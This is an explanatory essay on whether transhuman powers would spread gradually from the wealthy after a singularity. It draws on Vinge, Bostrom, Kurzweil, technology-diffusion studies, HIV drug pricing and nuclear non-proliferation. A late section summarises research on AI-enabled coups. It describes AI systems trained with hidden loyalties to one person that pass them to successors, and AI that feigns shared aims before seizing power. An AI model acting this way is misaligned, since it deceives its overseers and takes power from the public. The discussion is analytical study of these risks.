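# After a singularity, would transhuman powers spread gradually from the wealthy to everyone else?

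## The question and what would count as gradual diffusion

The technological singularity is the hypothetical arrival of self-improving, greater-than-human intelligence and the upheaval that would follow. People who expect a singularity often expect it to bring powers that no human now has, such as indefinite youth or a much larger mind, but they disagree about who would get these powers. The wealthy might get them first and everyone else later, or the few people who control the new intelligence might keep them for themselves.

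The disagreement came up on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. In *Writing about Singularity*, a forum member who was planning a novel asked for things to read and mentioned a particular interest in "the lag of the spread of the technology from the wealthy to the baselines" (baselines are people without enhancements). The member assumed that the rich would have the technology while the baselines waited, and planned to write about the oppression that might result. One commenter disputed that assumption, writing that slow diffusion after a singularity is possible in principle, but only "because the ruling power wants it that way".

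The novelist expected a lag because, according to the post, humanity has had the means to end war, poverty, famine and most infectious disease since the 1960s, but irrational ways of distributing wealth stand in the way. The post credits this claim to "many authors" without naming one, and it is surely too strong as history, since war had no obvious technical fix. Still, inventing something does not put it in the hands of the people who need it, and both sides of the exchange could accept this weaker claim. They disagree about the obstacle, which the novelist sees as money and bad institutions and the commenter sees as somebody's decision.

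### Singularity, explosion, superintelligence

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did much to popularize the word "singularity". His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as the first time he tried to write about the subject in print. He made the full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge described a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", caused by the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. He thought this could happen in several ways: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could "wake up" together with their users, people could become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman, or biological methods could improve the human brain.

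The word "singularity" also has an older, looser use. Vinge quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalling a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be approaching a singularity. Vinge remarks that von Neumann still appeared to be thinking of normal progress. This matters for diffusion because normal progress, however fast, yields products with prices and customers. Vinge thought superhuman minds were the essence of the singularity, and that without them there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The novelist's lag fits that glut fairly well, but the commenter was thinking about the superhuman minds.

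An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability because AI does the work of improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in the 1960s, in a passage that Vinge reprints. Suppose people build a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine can design a better machine than people could. The better machine can do the same, and human intelligence falls far behind. Good's reasoning doesn't establish how fast this would happen. Each round might take a day or a decade, and the gains might shrink from one round to the next.

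Good's machine is close to what later writers call a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Vinge distinguished two grades of it. "Weak" superhumanity is a human-quality mind that runs faster. At a million times human speed, the figure Vinge used, it would live through a year in about half a minute of outside time. "Strong" superhumanity is a mind of higher quality, which Vinge found hard to describe. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would produce a single human insight.

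The last term comes from transhumanism, a movement that wants people to be able to use technology to overcome basic human limits. In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defined a transhuman as an intermediate form between the human and the posthuman. A posthuman is someone whose basic capacities exceed ours by so much that they would no longer be clearly human by present standards. Bostrom thought the word "transhuman" too vague to settle whether people who use modern medicine and computers already qualify. A transhuman *power* can be defined more clearly, as any ability beyond the present human range. Bostrom's examples include unlimited youth and vigour, control over one's own moods, and an intellect as far above any living genius as humans are above other primates. Command of a superintelligence also counts, even if the person who has it is quite ordinary in body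 and mind.

Bostrom's formal definition of transhumanism includes "making widely available" enhancement technologies. That is an aim of the movement, not evidence about what would happen.

### When a power has spread

Gradual diffusion means that a power starts with a few people or with the wealthy and reaches more people over years or generations. Some delay is ordinary and has little to do with wealth. Bostrom notes that even a medical advance that fulfils its early promise usually takes ten years to get from proof of concept to commercial success. Diffusion also doesn't require everyone to use the power. Bostrom says transhumanists want people to be free to stay as they are, so a treatment has still reached the people who turn it down.

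Whether a lag is short enough to count as gradual diffusion depends on who is waiting. Someone who is twenty can wait thirty years for a rejuvenation treatment, but most people who are eighty would die before they got it.

Access also has to be distinguished from control. Access is being allowed to use a power, and control is being able to decide who may use it. Patients have access to a prescription drug, while the manufacturer, the regulator and the doctor each have some of the control. So a power can reach everyone while control over it stays where it began, and the people who have control can take the power back. In a list of research projects, Vinge proposed software that would let a team work as a kind of combined organism, but he added that in a political meeting such automation would "simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules". The rule-makers would become more powerful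 even though everyone in the room had the software.

For this reason, the number of users is less informative than it seems. In two possible worlds, 1% of people might have indefinite youth after five years, 20% after twenty years and everyone after fifty. In the first, many firms make the treatment and nobody can stop them. In the second, a small group releases it on a timetable and could stop at any time. Access spreads gradually in both worlds, but in the second, people outside the group can't rely on it. The LessWrong commenter was in effect claiming that only the second world is possible after a singularity.

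A person can also have more while holding a smaller share, because what they have equals their share multiplied by the total. If the total grows a thousandfold while someone's share falls to a hundredth of what it was, that person becomes ten times richer but far less important relative to everyone else.

The discussion in the LessWrong thread then turned to the total. The novelist wanted a society that stays on Earth, where people no longer die and energy is short, so most of them lie in stasis while the rest enjoy themselves until it is their turn to sleep. A commenter on *Writing about Singularity* objected that the Earth intercepts far less than 1% of the Sun's output (the true fraction is about one part in two billion), and that a very thin shell of solar collectors around the Sun might need no more mass than one large asteroid. The novelist conceded that such engineering was possible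 but still wanted a thrifty civilisation.

Whether transhuman powers count as having spread can depend on whether we measure what people have in absolute terms or relative to others. The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³. If eight billion people divided the Sun's output equally, each would get nearly 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, more than two thousand times what the whole species uses today. Somebody with only a thousandth of an equal share would still have about twice humanity's present supply. That person would be rich in energy but almost powerless in any contest with the people who hold the rest. A forecast that everyone will be better off can therefore be true alongside a forecast that nearly everyone will lose their influence, so neither rebuts the other.

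### Three powers that might spread differently

Whether a transhuman power would spread depends partly on how sharing it would affect the people who hold it. The power may be scarce, so that one person's use leaves less for others. It may be dangerous to others, which gives its holders a reason, or an excuse, to withhold it from people they do not trust. It may also be a positional good, meaning that its owner values having more of it than others, so sharing it destroys that advantage.

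Rejuvenation looks like the easiest transhuman power to share. A treatment may cost a great deal to discover, but the knowledge can be copied, and scarcity then depends on how hard each dose is to make. Bostrom describes molecular nanotechnology, a hoped-for technology in which machines would place atoms one by one and could also build copies of themselves, which would make the machines easy to produce in quantity. If something like that worked, doses need not be scarce for long. Sharing the treatment also has little downside for those who already have it, because a healthy ninety-year-old is no particular threat to them and their own youth loses hardly any value when others become young too.

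Even here, people who do not die would still need food, space and energy, which is why the novelist had them take turns in stasis. Scarcity can also be deliberate. One commenter in the thread recommended Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age* for its artificial class divisions in a society that has moved past scarcity, though another asked whether that society really had. Early recipients would also gain more than extra years. Bostrom suggests that an indefinitely long and healthy life would probably make anyone posthuman if they kept accumulating memories, skills and intelligence. People who had to wait for longer youth could then fall behind in those as well.

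An enlarged mind is harder to classify because it comes in degrees. Part of its value doesn't depend on what other people can do. Someone who can follow advanced physics, or hear more in a piece of music, loses nothing when others can too. But intelligence also helps people win contracts, lawsuits and elections, where the advantage comes from being smarter than the other side. Enlarged minds would be scarcer if each one needed a large bank of computers than if it needed only a drug.

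The danger increases the further minds are enlarged. Vinge counted improving human minds among the routes to the singularity, and thought it probably much easier than building an AI from nothing, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. A mind enlarged far enough is a superintelligence, and whoever has the first one is in much the same position as the owner of the first superintelligent machine. Modest enlargement might well spread as schooling did while the early holders kept the largest kind for themselves, so the gap could widen even as everyone's mind improved.

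With a superintelligence, the most important distinction is between access to it and command of it. Vinge pictured, as a wonderful dream and not as a forecast, a willing servant with a thousand times its owner's capabilities, which could satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. On that figure one such machine could serve a thousand people, so its services need not be especially scarce. Command is harder to share, because when two people give the machine incompatible instructions, at most one of them gets what they asked for, and some person or rule has to settle which. Command may also include the ability to overrule other people, which makes it dangerous to them in a way that youth is not. That ability is positional almost by definition, since it disappears once the others can overrule back. People could divide command among themselves, as they divide political power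 by voting, but they could not each have all of it in the way they could each have a course of treatment.

We can therefore consistently imagine a world where everyone is young, most people are somewhat cleverer than anyone is now, and eleven people control the machine. Someone who looked only at youth would conclude that diffusion had succeeded.

### The common assumption, and three answers

I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Most arguments about diffusion depend on a similar condition, either that the superintelligence obeys someone, which leaves the question of whom, or that it is well disposed to people in general, which leaves the question of what it would think good for them and how quickly it would provide it. Vinge thought neither assumption was safe,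 and wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. If no human controls the machine and it is indifferent to people, wealth would not give anyone earlier access to transhuman powers.

People who accept this assumption give three main answers. The first is that falling prices would spread the powers, because competing sellers have reason to make them affordable for nearly everyone. The second is that whoever controls the first superintelligence would decide who gets the powers, when, and on what terms. The third is that ownership of capital would determine the order in which people get them, because once machines do the work, people can pay only out of what they own.

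## The case that falling prices would spread the powers

In the first answer, a transhuman power is a product like any other. Bostrom (1998) gave an early version on the Extropians mailing list, a transhumanist discussion group, in a draft reply to the question of whether new technologies would benefit only the rich and powerful.

Bostrom's example was medicine. Usually only research subjects and the very rich get experimental procedures. As doctors make the procedures routine, costs drop, results improve and more people benefit. Laser knives for removing tumours and PET scanners had already reached many people in rich countries, and vaccines had become cheap enough to save millions of lives in poor ones. He still expected the greatest gains to go to people with resources, knowledge and the willingness to learn, and he left society to decide how much to redistribute. He thought that decision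 would be much like today's, except that there would be far more to divide. He also expected people and countries that refused the new technologies to fall behind.

The draft didn't explain why sellers would follow the pattern it described. McCluskey (1998), replying on the same list, suggested that they would make more money from a mass market. He asked how many investors had got rich from companies such as Intel, Coke and Disney, which price their products for tens or hundreds of millions of people, and how many from yachts and caviar. Some people do get very rich from luxuries, such as Bernard Arnault, whose company LVMH sells champagne and handbags, but sellers still have an incentive to reach more customers. A thousand customers paying $1 million each bring in $1 billion, while a hundred million paying $1,000 each bring in $100 billion, which a seller will prefer if extra units are cheap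 to make. This requires a hundred million people who each have $1,000 to spend.

The published *Transhumanist FAQ* kept the argument. Bostrom's 2003 edition and the later version 3.0, in Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?*, observe that an average citizen of a developed country lives better in many ways than a king did five hundred years ago. The king had a court orchestra but could easily die of pneumonia, while the citizen has recorded music and antibiotics. The comparison is fair for goods but less reassuring about power, because the citizen can't raise an army or tax a province.

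Both editions also concede that some technologies could widen inequality. Intelligence amplification, for example, might at first be so expensive that only the wealthiest could buy it, and they would then become smarter and earn even more. The FAQ proposes progressive taxation and public services, including genetic enhancements paid for by social security, and rejects a ban on the technology. Its argument therefore relies on both falling prices and public funding for those who still can't afford it.

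In its FAQ, Humanity+ advises readers who hope to become posthuman to save money for future life-extension treatments, among other things. This is sensible if the treatments are for sale and savings keep their value. But Humanity+ also describes the most important exception to its falling-price argument in the same FAQ. Someone might build the first superintelligence to serve a single person or a small group, in which case at most a tiny fraction of humans would enjoy the benefits of posthumanity.

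### Kurzweil and the gap that stays open

Joseph Ting, a public-health academic in Queensland, wrote to the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil with the worry that an elite might dominate the singularity. In their exchange, *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity* (Ting and Kurzweil, 2014), they drew opposite lessons from the mobile phone. Kurzweil wrote that information technology has a deflation rate of about 50%, presumably per year. Fifteen years earlier only the wealthy could afford a mobile phone, and by 2014 there were some six billion phones in the world, about a billion of them smartphones. He argued that the rich buy a technology while it still works badly, and that it is almost free by the time it works well. He expected 3D printing to do the same for physical goods.

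Ting accepted that phones had spread but said the gap in quality had not closed. A new iPhone differs greatly from a phone that can't reach the internet, and in poor countries even a good phone may depend on a slow network with patchy coverage. He expected the same for enhancements of the body: the best and cheapest versions would both improve, but a large gap would remain between them. VentureBeat's *Rich people will be thousands of times smarter than poor people* applies this to minds, imagining that in the 2030s the writer can afford to multiply his brain by 50 while plutocrats multiply theirs by 1,000.

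Kurzweil is talking about the price of a fixed capability, such as making a call, while Ting and VentureBeat compare what the rich and the poor have at the same moment. Suppose the quality of the best version doubles every year and poorer buyers always get it five years late. The best version is then always 2⁵, or 32, times as good as theirs, however much theirs improves. At the same rate of progress, the 20-fold lead of VentureBeat's plutocrat is a lag of only 4.3 years. If progress speeds up, as it would in an intelligence explosion, a lag of the same length produces a larger gap. The gap matters much more for intelligence used in competition than for rejuvenation.

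In *Will technology help or hinder* (Solman, 2012), a reader raised a simpler objection, describing a 55-year-old neighbour who had a nerve disease, used a wheelchair and had no health insurance. The neighbour kept a part-time job only because his wife came along to type and file, and he couldn't afford a smartphone. Solman answered that Kurzweil recognizes the divide and thinks technology will reduce it. Perhaps it will, but what the neighbour can buy depends on his budget as well as on prices, and Kurzweil's forecast covers only prices.

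### How long a household would wait

Suppose a rejuvenation treatment costs $10 million when it first goes on sale, its price halves every year, and a household can spend $1,000. The price has to fall by a factor of 10,000, which takes log₂(10,000), or about 13.3, halvings, so the household waits about 13.3 years. In general, if the starting price is P, the budget is B and the price halves every h years, the wait is h × log₂(P/B) years.

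The argument is attractive because waiting time depends on the logarithm of a household's budget, so very large differences in wealth become modest differences in waiting time as long as the price keeps halving. If it halves every year, a household with $100,000 to spend gets the treatment only 6.6 years before one with $1,000. By the same calculation, a public insurer that raised every household's budget from $1,000 to $100,000 would let them all get it 6.6 years sooner.

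| What the household faces | Wait |
|---|---|
| $100,000 to spend, price halves yearly | 6.6 years |
| $1,000 to spend, price halves yearly | 13.3 years |
| $10 to spend, price halves yearly | 19.9 years |
| $1,000 to spend, price falls 10% a year | 87 years |
| Budget starts at $1,000 and shrinks 20% a year, price halves yearly | 19.6 years |
| $1,000 to spend, price never falls below $2,000 | no end |
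| Nothing to spend | no end |
| Any budget, but the seller refuses to sell | no end |

If a household loses its income and nobody else pays, it cannot afford a treatment at any price above zero. This could happen if machines took over paid work. The price might also stop falling, because a treatment may need energy, materials or space that does not become cheaper. Bostrom saw a version of this problem with uploads, which are minds that run on computers. An upload might live on very little, without food or housing, but uploads could copy themselves so quickly that resources became scarce unless somebody regulated reproduction.

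The seller's refusal is the only row in the table where the buyer's wealth makes no difference. In a milder form of refusal, the only seller might keep charging $100,000 for the treatment even after the cost of making it falls to $1,000. Falling costs will therefore lower prices only if something forces the seller to pass the savings on.

### How technologies have spread between countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimates adoption lags for 15 technologies, including ships, telephones, electricity and computers, using data from 166 countries over two centuries. An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a particular country. Good records of first use are rare, so Comin and Hobijn infer the lag from the shape of the curve that tracks the technology's use. Use grows quickly just after a technology arrives and more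 slowly later, so a country whose curve is still bending sharply probably adopted the technology recently.

The average lag was 47 years in that draft and 45 in the published article, Comin and Hobijn (2010). The standard deviation was 39 years, so the average describes few cases well. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation and differences between countries for only 18%, with the rest shared or unexplained. Newer technologies spread faster, and this acceleration ran through the whole two centuries, so it began long before computers. These findings are encouraging for the first answer, though many people would not live long enough to wait 45 years for a treatment against ageing.

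After a technology arrives in a country, however, its use still has to spread. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separated the date of arrival from the intensity of use, which is roughly how much of the technology a country uses relative to the size of its economy. On a graph of use over time, a late arrival moves the curve to the right and low intensity moves it down. They estimated both for 25 technologies in 139 countries and kept the 65% of cases in which the estimates were plausible and precise. On average, a technology arrived in a country 42 years after it was invented. This lag fell from 130 years for mechanical spindles, invented in 1779, to 6 years for the internet.

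Non-Western countries were catching up with the West in how soon they adopted new technologies but falling behind in how intensively they used them. For each year later that a technology was invented, the adoption lag was about 1.1% shorter in non-Western countries and about 0.8% shorter in Western ones. But intensity of use in non-Western countries, relative to the West, was about 0.5% lower, which adds up to a drop of nearly 40% over a century. On average, countries used the technologies at 47% of the Western level. Comin and Mestieri calculate that these patterns of diffusion account for three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and non-Western countries from 1820 to 2000.

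The three medical procedures on the list are probably its closest comparisons to a rejuvenation treatment. Kidney transplants, liver transplants and heart surgery arrived after 13 to 19 years on average, which is quick. But usable estimates exist for only 16 to 24 countries, and in the bottom tenth of those, liver transplant use was about a seventh of the Western level or less. Transplants require surgeons, hospitals and donors as well as know-how. Rejuvenation might spread much better than transplants if it were a pill, but worse if it needed years of specialist care.

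*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, an earlier study of many more technologies by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries converged in their use of a typical technology by about 4% a year, and three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. This can be consistent with the divergence, because countries may gradually catch up in the use of telephones while the next technology opens a new gap. The study also found that countries differ about five times as much in their use of a typical technology as in income per person.

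The newest study, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), gives Kurzweil's side some support. It added wind and solar power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network to the older data, and found that lags fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. Overall, developing economies used technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced economies, but the figure was 110% for 2G networks, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G.

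These last figures count people who live within reach of a mobile network, whether or not they own a phone. In the same estimates, the average intensity is about 43% of the advanced level for cellphones themselves and about 44% for the internet. The convergence that Fink and colleagues find after 1990 comes entirely from the three kinds of network. Coverage has spread about as widely as Kurzweil's argument predicts, but use has not, which is roughly what Ting told him.

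All these studies measure adoption by country. A country counts as having the telephone once the richest residents of its capital do, so the adoption lag doesn't measure when a farmer gets one. The economists also chose technologies that became widespread enough to leave long records in many countries, so their sample was unlikely to include anything that a government kept secret or a treaty restricted.

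### HIV drugs

Most of the people who needed life-saving HIV drugs were poor and lived far from the companies that owned them. According to *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa*, the only available drug cost $8,000 a year in 1988, and delegates at an AIDS conference in Stockholm were already debating how people in poor countries could get it. From late 1996, patients in developed countries had a much better treatment that combined three drugs, but UN agencies, academics and major donors argued against providing it in poor countries and wanted the money spent on prevention. In 2000 the patent-holding companies still charged $10,000 to $15,000 per person per year. Their monopolies sustained that price, according to *Does the political will exist to bring quality-assured and affordable drugs*.

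The brand-name version of the most common first combination then fell in price from $10,439 in June 2000 to $727 in September 2001, according to *HIV Treatment as Prevention*, or nearly four halvings in fifteen months. Over the next seven years the price fell by another 54%, or slightly more than one halving. The cost of making the pills is unlikely to have fallen fourteenfold in fifteen months and then almost stopped falling, so the usual story, in which costs drop as procedures become routine, doesn't explain much here.

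Competition explains more of the fall in prices. India's 1970 patent law did not allow product patents on medicines, and under a World Trade Organization agreement the country did not have to introduce them until 2005. Until then, Indian firms could legally copy the drugs, compete with one another and combine several medicines in one pill. Patient groups in Thailand, Brazil, South Africa and elsewhere campaigned against the high prices. In May 2000 five pharmaceutical companies announced discounts for developing countries, but generic producers charged far less, as *Driving a decade of change* explains.

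Voluntary discounts usually lowered drug prices less than competition from generics did. Under tiered pricing, a company charges poorer countries less than richer ones. *A win-win solution?* cites a review of more than 7,000 purchases by developing countries from 2002 to 2007, in which the tiered price was 23% to 498% above the generic price for 15 of 18 HIV drugs. Price cuts also varied by country. *Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest* reports that the price of a year's supply of one drug combination fell from $12,569 to $1,484 in Haiti between May 2001 and May 2002, but only from $3,914 to $3,820 in Mexico.

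Many patients could not have paid even the lower price. In *A lifeline to treatment*, Waning, Diedrichsen and Moon (2010) credit the Indian manufacturers with making the rapid growth of treatment possible, but donors funded all 17,646 purchases they analysed, which 115 countries made between 2003 and 2008. By 2025 about 32.1 million of the 41.0 million people living with HIV were on treatment, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV Factsheet* (2026). This is a remarkable success, but nearly nine million people were still without treatment almost thirty years after the three-drug combinations appeared. Funding for HIV programmes in low- and middle-income countries has also begun to shrink, falling in constant dollars from $19.6 billion a few years earlier to $17.6 billion in the latest figures.

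Lenacapavir, a newer drug, got a generic version faster. This twice-yearly injection to prevent HIV infection won US approval in 2025, and the first generic followed in 2026. The generic should cost $40 a year in 120 low- and middle-income countries, while the US list price of the original is $28,218, according to Daily Sabah's *US FDA approves generic twice-yearly HIV prevention shot*. If the price halved every year, it would take about nine and a half years to fall from $28,218 to $40, but both prices apply at the same time. Americans can't buy the generic because Gilead Sciences, which makes the original, holds a US patent.

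Access to Gilead's HIV prevention drug has spread quickly, but the company has kept much of the control. To its credit, Gilead granted royalty-free licences to six generic manufacturers eight months before regulators approved the drug, as WSB Radio's *A generic HIV prevention drug arrives in Zambia* reports. The licences also list the countries where the manufacturers may sell, and many countries with high rates of HIV are not among them, according to AllAfrica's *Twice-Yearly HIV Prevention Shot Priced At $40* (2025). Health workers there have to wait for Gilead to change its mind or for the patents to expire.

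### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons did not spread in this way. The United States tested the first one in July 1945, and more than eighty years later only nine states have them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be fifteen to twenty-five such states in the 1970s. That forecast would have seemed plausible by the standards of the adoption studies, since the physics was widely known and many industrial countries could have afforded a programme.

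The existing nuclear powers worked to keep their number small. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states and requires the other members to give up such weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament negotiations. Inspectors monitor nuclear material, and supplier countries restrict the sale of equipment for making it. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built weapons anyway, so the restrictions have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but not stopped it.

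Nuclear weapons are only partly an example of withholding. Many governments did not want the bomb, and South Africa built several and then dismantled them. Some countries accepted a promise from the United States to defend them, which gave them some of the protection of nuclear weapons without any say over their use. Nuclear power stations spread to about thirty countries. So states shared one use of a technology and held back another, which may be the closest historical parallel to a world where everyone gets the rejuvenation treatment but a few people keep control of the superintelligence.

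### Prices and use of AI

The price of a fixed AI capability has fallen much faster than Kurzweil's 50%. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given score on a test fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. A group at MIT FutureTech later estimated a factor of 5 to 10. Even at a factor of 5, the household with $1,000 could afford a service that starts at $10 million in less than six years.

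But the MIT group also noted that much of the progress on difficult tests came from models that cost more to run. The best available ability remains expensive while last year's gets cheap, so the gap that Ting described can persist even though every price is falling fast.

People in richer countries still use AI more. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in September 2025 that a country with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% more use of Claude per working-age person. At that rate, a country with twice the income of another would have about 60% more use. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025, 24.7% of working-age people in the global North used generative AI, compared with 14.1% in the global South, and that the gap had grown since the first half of the year. Several companies offer a basic chatbot for free, so the price of the service can't be the only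 obstacle. People also need a device, electricity, a connection and a model that works well in their language.

### What the pattern depended on

The HIV and nuclear cases differ in ways that matter for transhuman powers. HIV drugs became cheap once several sellers could make them, and patients got them because someone, often a donor, could pay. Nobody had a security reason to keep the drugs from the poor. Most holders of nuclear weapons thought each new holder would make them less safe, and a would-be buyer's wealth made little difference.

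Rejuvenation could well follow the HIV pattern. Governments would have a financial reason to provide it, since they pay for much of old people's care. The weak point is income, because a household that depends on wages may lose them in the same upheaval that produces the treatment, and would then need someone else to pay for it.

Command of a superintelligence looks more like the nuclear case, because it could endanger everyone else. Its holder might also be able to stop rivals from building their own, which no drug company could do. Developers already keep some dangerous AI capabilities from the general public. Competing sellers might not appear at all if the first group is far enough ahead, but the economist Robin Hanson has argued from earlier transitions in economic growth that no group would get very far ahead.

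A chemist who buys an HIV pill can work out what is in it, and India's law allowed firms to make copies. An AI model is usually harder to copy, because customers buy only its answers and the model stays on the company's computers. A rival can learn something from the answers, and some developers publish open-weight models that anyone with the hardware can run. But if the first superintelligence were neither for sale nor easy to imitate, its owner could sell its products at falling prices for as long as the owner wished, and no other firm could supply them if the sales stopped.

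## The case that whoever controls the first superintelligence would decide

The falling-price argument depends on rival sellers, and a group with the only superintelligence might have no rivals. The LessWrong commenter who thought slow diffusion would need the ruling power's consent had this situation in mind. In the thread on *Writing about Singularity*, the commenter objected to picturing the singularity as a set of inventions, such as rejuvenation, that are then distributed through politics. The commenter thought the self-improving intelligence behind the inventions was what mattered, because it would make something or someone "omnipotent by human standards", which could then kill everyone, change people however it liked or rebuild the solar system.

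The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Self-improvement gives one party, either an AI or the people it obeys, overwhelming power over everyone else.
2. That party can grant or refuse every other transhuman power.
3. So transhuman powers spread slowly only if that party chooses.

A buyer's wealth appears nowhere in this argument. If it is sound, a billionaire outside the group waits for permission like everyone else.

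The commenter did describe how a slow release might come about. A small clique owns and operates the first superintelligence, keeps the new technologies to itself for a while, and intends to share them once outsiders meet certain conditions. But the commenter added two claims that make such a plan look unstable:

4. Whatever changes the clique wanted in outsiders, it could impose quickly by force.
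5. The clique's members would not stay separate from the power they command, because sooner or later one of them would want to be the omnipotent being.

The commenter largely assumed that self-improvement would lead to overwhelming power. Bostrom and the research organisation Forethought have argued for a similar claim in more detail.

### A superintelligence built for a few people

The FAQ makes an exception to its falling-price argument for the case where the first superintelligence serves one person or a small group, perhaps its programmers or the company that commissioned it. Bostrom (2003) argued that such a machine might become very powerful because it would plan better than people do and could quickly develop new technologies. He classed this outcome as an existential risk, his term for an event that would either end intelligent life or permanently and drastically cripple its potential.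 Nobody would have to die, and people outside the group might even live comfortably, but Bostrom counted it as a catastrophe because almost none of them would ever get to live posthuman lives.

Bostrom was much less worried about enhanced people in general. He pointed out that the tallest 90% of the population could already band together to kill or enslave the shortest 10%, but they don't. Laws and institutions protect weak people without making everyone equally strong, though this only works while the police and courts are stronger than any one offender. Bostrom treated a being that could take over the planet as a separate case, and thought its builder would be obliged to make sure beforehand that it was humane.

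Eleven years later Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, compared people living alongside such a machine to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on us than on them. He called the position of the machine or its owner a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether a lead is large enough depends on what everyone else has. A weapon that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also notes that domination may be much harder than threatening destruction. A country with enough missiles to destroy every city on Earth would still have trouble controlling which drugs clinics in those cities prescribe.

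In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) used "singleton" to mean a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and has effective control over the main features of its territory, including taxes. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligence that enforced a few background rules and otherwise stayed out of sight. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. This could happen if somebody gained a decisive lead and used it to stop everyone else from catching up.

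The most important feature of a singleton for diffusion is that there are no independent states outside it. Bostrom observes that when a state stagnates today, technologies from other states may filter in, some of its people may emigrate, and foreign governments may intervene. People under a bad singleton would have none of these remedies. African patients got cheap HIV drugs partly because India's patent law let Indian firms copy them, but under a singleton no separate jurisdiction could allow such copying unless the ruler tolerated it. The regime might also never fall, since Bostrom thought surveillance and mind control could make a singleton permanent.

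### Why a ruler would no longer need willing helpers

Anyone seeking to rule has always needed many others to cooperate. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine what happens when AI removes that need. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking, and that can control robots that replace soldiers and manual workers.

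Even a dictator depends on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, leak, strike or do the job badly, so the ruler has to pay, persuade or frighten them. Coups are rare in mature democracies partly because soldiers there mostly stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect one another to do the same, but worldwide more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010.

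An AI workforce could remove this check. If developers trained the systems to obey one person, the systems would not need wages, fear prosecution or have relatives among the protesters. Strikes would stop mattering once machines did the work. Forethought adds that after the takeover, the ruler could replace even the people who had helped.

This matters for diffusion because rulers have often shared benefits to get people's cooperation. A government that needs soldiers and taxpayers has a reason to keep them healthy and fairly content. A ruler who doesn't need other people might still share, but would no longer have to. Forethought compares this change to the "resource curse", in which governments that live off natural resources instead of taxes become less accountable to their citizens.

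Forethought describes two other dangers. Someone might build AI systems that appear to serve an institution but secretly obey one person, and each generation of systems could pass this hidden loyalty on to the next. Or a few people might have sole use of the most capable systems, because fewer projects lead the field and those projects withhold their systems' most dangerous abilities from the public. Even a small group could then have an enormous AI workforce. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or billions of copies, if each copy were as efficient as a human brain.

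A coup gives its leaders control of one country, which is much less than the commenter's argument requires. Forethought argues that if rapid AI progress had made one country dominant over all the others, whoever seized that country could in effect control the world. This claim is more modest than a claim of omnipotence and better supported, but the outcome it describes requires both the dominance and the seizure.

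The people who took power this way might also lose it to their own AI. Forethought warns that if the AI only pretended to share their aims, their coup might succeed for a while, and then the AI would seize power for itself. No human could then grant transhuman powers to anyone else.

### Would one party be far enough ahead?

Suppose instead that five developers had comparable superintelligences. No single developer could deny rejuvenation to the world, because patients it turned away could go to another. If each developer had a 90% chance of refusing and decided independently, the chance that all five would refuse would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten developers, it would be about 35%.

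Rival owners of superintelligences might not decide independently. The nuclear powers agreed to withhold the bomb from other countries through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and these owners would have a similar reason to withhold the means of building more superintelligences. They would have much less reason to agree to withhold rejuvenation. So if several owners had comparable power, the by-design argument would fail for rejuvenation but might hold almost as well for command of a superintelligence.

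Whether one party would be alone in the lead depends on how fast AI improves and how quickly others can copy it. Even a party that is clearly ahead may not have a decisive lead. Members of an online reading group on Bostrom's book debated this in the comments on *Superintelligence 7*, by KatjaGrace (2014). One argued that a team with a $1 billion budget would not have to outproduce the rest of the world, since it might only have to overpower the armies, or could steal what others produced. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would leave the team with only a modest fraction of the world's output (about $10 trillion, or roughly an eighth of the total at the time). After a 1,000-fold rise, the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries.

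Christiano thought such a firm was significantly more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with stealing from everyone else. He accepted that a very fast jump in AI's abilities could produce a decisive lead, especially if it surprised most of the world, but without such a jump he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

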